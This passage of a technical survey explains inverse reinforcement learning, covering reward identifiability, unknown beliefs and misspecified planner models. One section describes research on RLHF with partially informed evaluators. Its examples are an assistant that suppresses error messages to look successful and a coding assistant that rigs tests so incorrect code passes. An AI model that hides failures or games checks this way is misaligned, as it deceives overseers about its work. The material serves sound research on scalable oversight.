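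Their other assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. The smallest possible number of features is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they use convex approximations. Both assumptions are about people's goals, and a person who changes their mind every day can violate them while behaving in a way that a steadier reward also explains.

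### Transfer to a new environment

An observer may not need to identify the reward if it only has to work in one new environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017)) notes that earlier work with several environments tried to reproduce behaviour in those environments, and makes new tasks the goal instead. For soft-optimal agents, Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which every reward that fits settings 1 and 2 gives the right policy in setting 3. In the notation above, it is

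$$\mathcal{K}_1 \cap \mathcal{K}_2 \subseteq \mathcal{K}_3 .$$

Watching an expert in the new setting would not rule out any more rewards. One can also check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

Transfer is often possible even when the reward can't be identified. In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, wind pushes an agent around a grid. No number of experts is enough to identify the reward, because the wind is exogenous. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the inferred reward gave the right policy under a new pattern. Likewise, observing two firms with low volatility in productivity (0.02 and 0.04) was enough to predict the behaviour of a firm with a volatility of 0.6. Observing policies at two discount rates is also enough to predict behaviour at any third rate in the same environment if some action's transition matrix commutes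 with all the others. An action that leaves every state unchanged meets this condition.

If the condition fails, the damage has no upper limit unless we put bounds on the reward. Suppose a function $g$ is in $\mathcal{K}_1$ and $\mathcal{K}_2$ but not in $\mathcal{K}_3$. If $R$ fits the observed behaviour, then $R + cg$ and $R - cg$ fit it too, for any number $c$. In the new setting, however, some policies earn more of $g$ than others. Let $D$ be the gap between the highest and lowest values of $g$ that a policy can achieve there, from a starting state where they differ, and let $D_R$ be the same gap for $R$. For any helper policy $\sigma$, adding the two regrets gives

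$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R + cg) + \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R - cg) \;\geq\; cD - 2D_R ,$$

so at least one of the regrets is at least $\tfrac12 cD - D_R$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases.

Even with modest numbers, the result can be as bad as possible for the person. In the earlier example, a helper that wrongly infers a reward for walking into B leaves B and pushes on the jammed door forever. If the person likes being in B, they lose 13.86, the largest loss any policy starting from B could cause.

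### Strategic games

In a game, each player is part of the others' environment, so it can create new environments for them by changing its own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who choose patrols and poachers who react to them. They measure how much the leader loses by choosing the best policy for the follower's inferred reward rather than the true one, and don't require the leader to recover the true reward exactly.

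Suppose rangers patrol the north or the south of a park and want to keep poachers out of the north. Some poachers avoid patrols, with a reward of $-1$ for being in the same area as the rangers and 1 for being elsewhere. Others assume that rangers patrol where the animals are, and have the opposite reward. If the rangers divide their time equally between the two areas, both types of poacher choose each area half the time, and more data from this patrol will never distinguish them. But if the rangers always patrol the north and the follower temperature is 1, poachers who avoid them go north 12% of the time and poachers who follow them go north 88% of the time. Whatever patrol the rangers choose without knowing the type, at least one type will go north at least 38 percentage points more often than it would under the best patrol for that type.

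In this small example, patrolling the north 60% of the time would be enough to reveal the type. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader that observes the follower under a single fixed policy can still have a loss above some constant, whichever policy it picks and however much data it collects. In their solution, the leader keeps choosing policies that will reveal more about the follower's reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the leader's loss after $K$ interactions is at most about $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that in the hardest games no method can do better than a multiple of $\sqrt{d/K}$, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many interactions.

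## When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

The results so far assume that the agent sees the current state and knows how its environment works. People see part of what is going on and guess the rest. A poker player who makes a losing call may have misread the opponent, or may want the opponent to win.

When the state is hidden, the planner contains a *prior*, which gives the agent's probability for each state before any observation, and a rule for updating those probabilities. An observer who doesn't know the prior has to infer it from the same choices used to infer the reward.

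### Trading beliefs against payoffs

Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, and a person bets on left or right. A losing bet pays nothing. Ann thinks the coin is under the left cup with probability 0.8, and a win is worth 1 to her under either cup. Ben thinks the cups are equally likely, but for sentimental reasons a win on the left is worth 1.6 to him and a win on the right only 0.4. The expected payoffs are

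$$\text{Ann: } 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8 \ \text{ and } \ 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2, \qquad \text{Ben: } 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8 \ \text{ and } \ 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

Any planner that uses only expected payoffs will make Ann and Ben behave identically.

The trade works for any number of states and actions. Let $b(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$ and $u(a,s)$ the payoff of action $a$ in that state. For any other belief $b'$ that gives every state a positive probability, define

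$$u'(a,s) = \frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}\, u(a,s).$$

Since $b'(s)\,u'(a,s) = b(s)\,u(a,s)$, each action has the same expected payoff under $(b', u')$ as under $(b, u)$. If payoffs can vary with the state in any way, the observer can assign the agent any such belief $b'$ and find payoffs to match.

New information doesn't help if the agent always takes the best action. Suppose Ann and Ben get a hint that points to the correct cup 90% of the time, and both know this. In general, let $L(o \mid s)$ be the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the expected payoff after the observation is

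$$\frac{1}{Z_b(o)} \sum_s b(s)\, L(o \mid s)\, u(a,s), \qquad Z_b(o) = \sum_s b(s)\, L(o \mid s).$$

The sum is the same for Ann and Ben. $Z_b(o)$, how likely each person thought the observation was, differs between them but is the same for both bets. So they rank the bets in the same order after every hint, even after a hundred hints.

A helper with better information than Ann and Ben needs to know which of them it is working for. Suppose it knows that the coin is under the left cup with probability 0.3. It should bet on the right cup for Ann, since the expected value to her is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the left. It should still bet on the left cup for Ben, because he values that bet at 0.48 and a bet on the right at 0.28. A helper has to distinguish a person's beliefs from their preferences if it is to correct false beliefs without overriding those preferences.

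### What noise reveals

If Ann and Ben choose noisily, the factor $Z_b(o)$ starts to matter. For a single bet, the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal planners are the same. This *softmax* planner responds to the difference between expected payoffs, and $Z_b(o)$ stretches or shrinks that difference. At a temperature of $\lambda = 0.5$ the choices are:

| | Ann's expected payoffs (left, right) | Ann bets left | Ben's expected payoffs (left, right) | Ben bets left |
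|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.80, 0.20 | 77% | 0.80, 0.20 | 77% |
| Hint points left | 0.97, 0.03 | 87% | 1.44, 0.04 | 94% |
| Hint points right | 0.31, 0.69 | 32% | 0.16, 0.36 | 40% |

An observer can calculate the prior from these percentages. Under the softmax planner, the log odds of betting left equal the payoff difference divided by $\lambda$. The payoff difference before the hint is the average of the differences after it, weighted by how likely the person thinks each hint is. Ann's log odds are 1.2 with no hint, 1.89 after a left hint and $-0.77$ after a right one. The weighted average equals 1.2 only if she gave the left hint a probability of 0.74. Since the hint is right 90% of the time, her prior for the left cup is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 for Ben. The observer doesn't need to know $\lambda$, as long as it stays the same before and after the hint.

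However, all of this depends on the noise being exactly softmax. Suppose Ann and Ben instead bet on each cup with probability proportional to its expected payoff. Dividing both payoffs by $Z_b(o)$ doesn't change their ratio, so both people bet left 80% of the time with no hint, 97% after a left hint and 31% after a right one. An observer who wrongly assumes softmax will fit these percentages perfectly with a prior of 0.5 and a win on the left worth about three times as much as a win on the right. This account is wrong about both Ann's beliefs and her preferences, and her choices can't reveal the error.

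The timing of the noise also matters. If the softmax applies once, when the person picks a complete plan for what to do after each hint, Ann and Ben are again indistinguishable, because each plan has the same expected payoff for Ann as for Ben.

In the economic version of the model that Kang describes, the noise comes from private bonuses with the same spread at every step. The observer never sees these bonuses. Their equal spread is assumed for convenience, and here that assumption is the observer's only basis for telling Ann from Ben.

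### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists know this problem as *state-dependent utility*. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave axioms for choices among acts, which are rules that assign a consequence to each state of the world. He proved that a person whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a probability distribution. That distribution is unique only if a given consequence has the same utility in every state.

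The axioms can't guarantee this. They require a person to *rank* consequences the same way in every state, which an observer can check, but the strength of the preference may still vary. Ben prefers winning to losing whichever cup hides the coin, so he meets this requirement. Savage's theorem then represents him with a utility that ignores the cup and a probability of 0.8 that the coin is under the left one, which is Ann's belief and not his.

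In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he might prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a fair coin, even if he thinks her chances are even. Anyone who infers his probabilities from his bets will conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than die.

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind addressed the problem by also using hypothetical choices made under stated probabilities as evidence. In the cup game, we could ask what each person would do if a fair coin toss had decided where the coin went. Ann would be indifferent and Ben would bet left. Once the observer knows the payoffs, ordinary bets reveal the beliefs. But the observer must either trust what people say they would do or be able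 to control what they believe.

### What economists assume

In sequential problems, the agent also has beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust treat the discount rate, the reward and these beliefs as one set of unknowns, and point out that a policy contains far fewer numbers than this set. In the example of a person who moves between rooms A and B, the policy consists of two probabilities. To explain it, the observer needs nine numbers: a discount rate, four rewards and four probabilities for where the actions lead.

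Cao and colleagues' formula for soft-optimal agents still applies, but it now uses the transition probabilities that the *agent* believes in. For any such beliefs, the formula gives rewards that fit the policy, so without limits on the reward, a single policy cannot rule out any beliefs.

Suppose the door from A to B is jammed and the person tries it 80% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. They may think the door works and like being in B, without caring about the door itself. Or they may know it is jammed and enjoy pushing it, with a reward 1.39 higher than for standing still. A helper should repair the door in the first case, but may have no reason to in the second.

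Economists usually handle this by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from data on what happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In the jammed door example, it leads the analyst to conclude that the person likes pushing doors. In general, any mistake in the agent's beliefs shows up in the estimated reward.

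"Model-free" IRL feeds the recorded next states directly into the estimate without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain that this implicitly treats the recorded states as what the agent expected. In one example they describe, Lee, Sudhir and Wang study people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. That choice depends on how good readers expect later episodes to be. Because these expectations are hard to specify, the method uses the episodes that actually followed in their place. If readers are too hopeful about the next episode, we expect the estimate to overstate how much they enjoy reading.

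The opposite approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust also discuss, studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form of the beliefs. This let them estimate each server's subjective probability of winning after serving in each direction. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This reward assumption is plausible for professionals, but it has the same role as Savage's fixed utilities. It rules out a server who takes special satisfaction in winning with one type of serve.

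### Inverse reinforcement learning under partial observation

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. An agent in a POMDP can act well by keeping track of its belief. After it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

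The belief $b$ serves as the state, and a policy maps beliefs to actions. The reward for action $a$ at belief $b$ is the average $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, so the reward function depends on only one number per state-action pair, even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011) studied IRL for agents of this kind, following an earlier version in which Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's original algorithm to them. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their learner receives either the expert's policy, or the expert's prior and a record of observations and actions. In the second case, the learner can use the update formula to reconstruct the expert's belief at every step. Choi and Kim write the policy as a finite-state machine, in which each node is an action and each observation determines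 the next node. This keeps the policy finite, but solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, so the approach is difficult to scale.

In the cup game, knowing the prior lets the learner narrow down the bettor's preferences. Suppose a perfectly rational bettor goes left without a hint and otherwise follows the hint. If the learner knows that the prior for the left cup is $b$, it can infer that a win on the left is worth between $(1-b)/b$ and $9(1-b)/b$ times as much to the bettor as a win on the right. This range is 0.25 to 2.25 for $b = 0.8$ and 1 to 9 for $b = 0.5$. Ben's true ratio is 4, so a learner that assumed he had Ann's prior would exclude his actual preferences. If the learner knows nothing about the prior, the same choices are consistent with any positive ratio.

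*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes this case from one where the expert sees everything and the learner sees only part of the demonstration, for example because walls hide part of the route. Bogert and Doshi respond by leaving out the hidden stretches and comparing behaviour only where the learner can see it. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) adds that even the correct reward may not lead the learner to behave like the expert, because the learner has less information when it acts. For example, an expert who can see the coin bets on the right cup, but a learner who can't see it would do well to get a hint first.

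### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people see pairs of runs and say which is better. These comparisons are the behaviour from which developers infer a reward. As the systems do longer tasks with more tools, evaluators see less of what the systems did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees a record $o$ of each run, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what happened.

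Let $G$ be the evaluator's return function, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be a matrix with one row for each possible record, containing the evaluator's probabilities for the runs that might lie behind it. The evaluator's expected score for a record is $(\mathbf{B}G)(o)$, and the probability of preferring $o$ to $o'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')\right]/\lambda\right)} .$$

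Standard training ignores $\mathbf{B}$ and assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good each run *looks*. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant that installs software can suppress error messages. If the evaluator too readily trusts logs that show no errors, training favours an assistant that hides its failures.

They prove a general result for the case where each state always produces the same observation. Suppose one policy is optimal only for the mistaken return and another is optimal only for the true return. Compared with the second, the first must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the evaluator overestimate the policy's results by more on average. Overjustification means giving up true value in order to be underestimated less. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole supervision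 meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

If the developers know $\mathbf{B}$, they can do better. Unlimited comparisons reveal the differences between the entries of $\mathbf{B}G$. Lang and colleagues prove that the return functions that fit are exactly

$$G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every record ($\mathbf{B}G' = 0$), and it must be a sum of step-by-step rewards, since $G$ is one. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best.

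The ambiguity remains in the installation example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average return over the two cases. Suppose the evaluator believes that one successful log in ten came from an assistant that suppressed errors. Adding 90 to the return for those runs and subtracting 10 from the return for the honest ones leaves the average unchanged. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs could therefore still infer a high return for hiding errors.

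The second condition can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an assistant chooses between two jobs in the morning and again in the afternoon, and the log shows how often it did each job but not the order. A change to the return that balances out for the evaluator would have to raise the return of one order and lower that of the other. If the return is an undiscounted sum of rewards for the jobs, both orders must have the same return, so no such change is possible. In a less obvious example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant can make its log longer to prove that an installation worked, and the feedback again determines the return up to a constant.

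They tested both examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the evaluator's true beliefs found it in three settings, although in one of these the ambiguity remained and they attribute the success to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors.

Developers will know $\mathbf{B}$ only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ lead to small errors in the inferred return. Large errors bring back the problem of Ann and Ben, because an evaluator who likes a silent log may trust the assistant, or may know that it hides errors and not mind.

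People don't form a probability for every possible run of a complex system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of a run that a person cares about. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed the ball was grasped, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, not that they value the hand hovering in front of the ball.

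Let $f(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in run $\xi$, and let $e(o)$ list how strongly the evaluator believes each is present after seeing record $o$. The same unknown weights $w$ determine both the true return and the evaluator's score:

$$G(\xi) = f(\xi) \cdot w, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = e(o) \cdot w .$$

Lang and Forré assume that we know the features, $f$, $e$ and the scores, but not the weights $w$. A change $v$ to the weights is undetectable if $e(o) \cdot v = 0$ for every record $o$. The ambiguity is the set of changes $f(\xi) \cdot v$ that undetectable changes $v$ make to the true returns, excluding any $v$ that background knowledge about the weights rules out. There is no ambiguity if every run's true features are a weighted combination of feature lists that the evaluator has believed at some point.

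For example, suppose a programming assistant's return depends on two features, "the tests pass" and "the code is correct". The evaluator sees only the test report and always takes a pass as proof of correct code, so the believed features are $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. If the evaluator gives a passing report a score of 10, the two weights must add up to 10. But if the assistant rigs the tests so that incorrect code passes, the true features are $(1,0)$ and the return is the first weight alone, which could be anything.

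Suppose the evaluator now sees a made-up case, clearly labelled, in which the tests pass but the code is wrong. If they score it 0, the weights must be 0 and 10, so the return of every rigged run is 0, including runs that would have fooled the evaluator. Knowing in advance that passing tests have no value in themselves would also have settled the weights.

Lang and Forré show that a belief model can already contain the return we are trying to infer. In their example, the only feature is "goodness", with $f$ equal to the true return and $e$ equal to the evaluator's score. This model fits any evaluator, but we can't write it down without knowing the true return. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to determine than the return itself.

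They also relax the requirement that the model be exact. The model only needs to *cover* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true model allows. A covering model that also leaves no ambiguity gives the correct return. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that human concepts are linear combinations of what the network already represents. They offer this as a preliminary proposal for later experiments to test.

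## When the assumed planner is only partly right

Nobody has an exact model of how people plan, and an observer who allows every conceivable planner learns nothing about the reward. Most practical work falls between these extremes. An observer can infer which of a small family of planners fits, or assume a single planner and hope that its errors don't matter much.

### A small family of planners

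*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers agents that may have false beliefs and may change their minds. For example, an agent prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but takes the 100 when the thirtieth day comes. It changes its mind because of *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts $1/(1+kd)$ as much as the same reward now, so the reward gains weight quickly as the agent gets close. Sophisticated agents foresee this change of mind, unlike naive ones.

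The agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one episode, Alice passes the turning for the nearer donut branch and heads for the café, but enters the second branch on the way. Suppose that $k = 1$, that the nearer branch is 2 steps from the start and the café 5, and that the second branch is 2 steps before the café. Let $D$ be the value she places on donuts and $C$ the value she places on the café. She skips the nearer branch only if $C/6 > D/3$, and she enters the second only if $D > C/3$. So if she is naive, she values the café between two and three times as much as the donuts. An agent with a constant discount rate would never change its mind like this, so an observer who assumes a constant rate has to treat the detour as noise.

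If the observer also allowed the negation of the naive planner, Alice's walk would fit equally well with a café that is two to three times as *bad* as the donuts. Evans and colleagues' family contains no such planner. Its agents choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\alpha$ times the action's expected value, where $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). Because $\alpha$ is never negative, the sign of the preferences is fixed in advance, and the observations are needed only to infer their relative sizes.

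Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer an agent's values, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In their clearest example, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoids temptation. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the inference is that the agent prefers donuts and that the trip to the café was noise.

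They had no true preferences to check these answers against, so they compared the answers with the judgements of volunteers. When 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated explanations of single episodes, they gave the highest ratings to temptation and its avoidance. Another 71 people, who had not seen those earlier choices, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one donut branch. The model ranked the same three types of explanation highest. In the example with three meals, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong evidence.

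Agreement with volunteers is evidence that the model captures how people explain each other's behaviour. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, the model could match their judgments and still be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

This success is consistent with Skalse and Abate's later negative result for agents with non-exponential discounting. Their result allows any reward function, whereas here only the rewards of a few restaurants are unknown.

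### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

Suppose the person's true planner is $g$ and the true reward is $R^*$, so the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$. The observer assumes a planner $f$ and settles on a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if this always leads to a reward equivalent to the true one:

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad R_1 \equiv R_2 .$$

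Their definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that $f$ leads to a reward equivalent to the true one when $f$ is correct. They use two standards of equivalence. The weak standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

One lemma does most of the work. A planner $f$ that leads to an equivalent reward when correct tolerates a different planner $g$ exactly when

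$$g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. To see why, take any reward $R$. Since $f$ can produce the policy $g(R)$, some reward $t(R)$ makes it do so, and robustness requires $t(R)$ to be equivalent to $R$.

Skalse and Abate prove that rewards equivalent under the strict standard differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number. Shaping and redistribution don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy, and multiplying the reward has the same effect as dividing the temperature by the same number. The only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is therefore a wrong temperature, including one that varies with the reward. The same argument works for the soft-optimal model.

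| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is unknown even without errors) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any planner that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and others that are hard to describe simply | Wrong temperature |

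The Boltzmann model does well under the weak standard because it treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. Suppose someone picks the best of three options 50% of the time, the worst 40% and the middle one 10%. An observer using this model identifies the best option but ranks the worst above the middle one. A helper that maximizes the inferred reward therefore chooses correctly while the best option is available, but picks the worst one when it isn't.

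This tolerance covers unusual noise but not a bias that makes the wrong action the most common one. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A Boltzmann model may predict this person's behavior very accurately and still infer that they want to smoke.

Two standard models can imply different best actions, even when neither model is obviously unreasonable. In the earlier example of two doors, suppose the single button behind the first door is worth 1.5 instead of 1, while the two buttons behind the second remain worth 1 each. A soft-optimal person with a temperature of 1 and no discounting still values the second room at 1.69, and chooses it 55% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the second door is better. The observer's model fits the person's choice of door exactly, but a helper that uses it chooses the second door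 and loses 0.5 in reward on every visit.

### A wrong discount rate or a wrong map

The observer also has to assume a discount rate and transition probabilities. Suppose someone chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 two steps later, with a temperature of 1. Their discount rate is 0.5, so the later reward is worth 0.75 to them and they take the immediate one 56% of the time. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 1, but assumes a discount rate of 0.9, solves $0.81\,r = 0.75$ and concludes that the later reward is 0.93. If both rewards become immediately available, a helper that relies on this estimate will choose the reward of 1 over the reward of 3.

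If the helper plans in the original situation with the same wrong discount rate that the observer used, the two errors cancel and it takes the immediate reward, as the person usually does. More generally, if the person is Boltzmann-rational with one discount rate and the observer assumes another, such a helper takes the person's most frequent action in every state. The error appears when the helper uses the inferred reward with a different discount rate or in a different environment, which is usually the reason for inferring a reward.

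Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects nearly every plausible planner model. If potential shaping doesn't change a model's policies, the model is not robust to a wrong discount rate, even by the weak standard, because a shaping term that preserves the optimal policy at one rate can change it at another. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state. If redistribution doesn't change a model's policies, the model is not robust to wrong transition probabilities. They found the discount-rate result surprising, because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to work out afterwards which rate a person used.

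Limiting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition has a reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

These theorems require the optimal policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expected that small errors in the discount rate would usually lead to similar policies. Their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies the size of the errors, and Skalse later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the misspecification each model tolerates.

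A small error in the assumed discount rate can cause a large error in the inferred reward when the delay is long. If a person's discount rate is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99, the observer will estimate a reward 50 steps away at $(0.98/0.99)^{50}$, or 60%, of its true size. If the person's rate is 0.95 and the observer still assumes 0.99, the estimate falls to 13%.

Inferred rewards are also sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions, because an observer who uses the Boltzmann model infers rewards from the logarithms of action probabilities. If a person makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 choices and the observer's estimate is once in 1,000, the inferred reward for the mistake is too high by 2.3 times the temperature, even though the two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

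### When a small error does large damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct planner guarantees a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward with parameters $\theta$ and choose the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure planner error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average difference between the log of the true probability of the person's action and the log of the probability the assumed planner gives it.

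Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any recorded data and any assumed planner, they construct a true planner that is as close to the assumed one as we like, but for which the inferred parameters are very far from the true ones. The error can be at least half the width of the whole parameter range. (They state a larger constant, which can't hold when the inferred value is in the middle of the range.)

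The construction adds a tall, extremely narrow spike of probability around each recorded action, but only when the reward has its true value. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly change the overall behaviour, but they make the true planner's probability density higher at the recorded actions than at any other action. The observer's model has no spikes, so the observer infers a different reward from those actions.

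This would happen by chance only if the person's actions kept landing on the spikes. If the spikes contain 1% of the probability and the data consist of ten independent actions, the chance that all ten land there is one in $10^{20}$. The person would therefore almost never produce this data set, even though each action in it is the one with the highest density. Hong and colleagues say the result is therefore unlikely to matter in practice.

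Their positive result assumes that the log of each action probability is *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount $c > 0$ in every direction. They also assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the planner were correct. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the planner error.

With unlimited data the proof is short. Let $D(\theta)$ be the divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed planner's behaviour under parameters $\theta$. The observer picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $D$. Strong concavity of the log probabilities makes $D$ curve upwards by at least $c$, so for the true parameters $\theta^*$,

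$$D(\theta^*) \;\geq\; D(\tilde\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\,\lVert \theta^* - \tilde\theta \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \frac{c}{2}\,\lVert \theta^* - \tilde\theta \rVert^2 .$$

Here $D(\theta^*)$ is the planner error, and rearranging gives the bound. This version of the argument needs strong concavity only for the assumed planner, so it holds even if the true planner has spikes. With enough data, the observer would see how rarely the person acts on the spikes.

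The strength of the bound depends on $c$. Suppose the only unknown is the difference in reward between two options, and the planner is softmax with a temperature of 1. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, the curvature is $p(1-p)$. If $p$ stays between 10% and 90% for all plausible rewards, then $c = 0.09$, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.47 in the reward. If $p$ can reach 99.9%, then $c$ is about 0.001, and the same divergence allows an error of 4.5. The guarantee weakens as the person becomes more reliable, and it disappears if the person never errs.

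Strong concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person go up must choose between two separate ranges, and a small error in the assumed planner could change which one the observer chooses.

They prove that when the assumed discount rate is wrong, the planner error is at most proportional to the error in the rate, but the constant of proportionality is very large for patient agents. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound allows a divergence of 500. By comparison, mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 99.9% of the time gives a divergence of 2.8. The theorem is therefore little help in judging any particular case, and the practical evidence comes from experiments.

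In one set of experiments, simulated agents crossed 8-by-4 grids with lava squares and a 30% chance of slipping. They could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or go to a nearer square worth 1. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In another set, the observer tried to infer where the landing pad was in the game Lunar Lander from demonstrators who misjudged their engines or were still learning to play. In both sets, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the planner error.

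Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these games, treated it as the true human policy, and gradually shifted the assumed planner from near-optimal play towards it. The reward estimate improved as the planner got closer to this policy, and no small planner error led to a terrible estimate. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number in each experiment, which left little room for a wrong explanation.

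### Biased people can reveal more

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more from that person than from a perfect planner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of bias and noise, including short-sightedness, optimism and excessive aversion to losses, by changing one part of the calculation of long-run value at a time. The observer knew the bias exactly and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

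In one experiment, a driver wants to merge into another lane while keeping up speed, and the observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The driver repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and then acts. A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. A driver who looks three or five steps ahead also merges if the weight is low, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if the weight is high enough.

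| Steps the driver looks ahead | Average log loss | Equivalent probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The *log loss* is the negative log of the probability the observer gives to the truth, so lower is better. Guessing among four candidates gives the truth a probability of 25%, so the observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, who was also the best at merging. A bad plan may depend more on the person's goal than a good plan, which is often good for many different goals.

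Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. After 30 observed steps, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality, and optimism did best. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, were less informative than perfect rationality.

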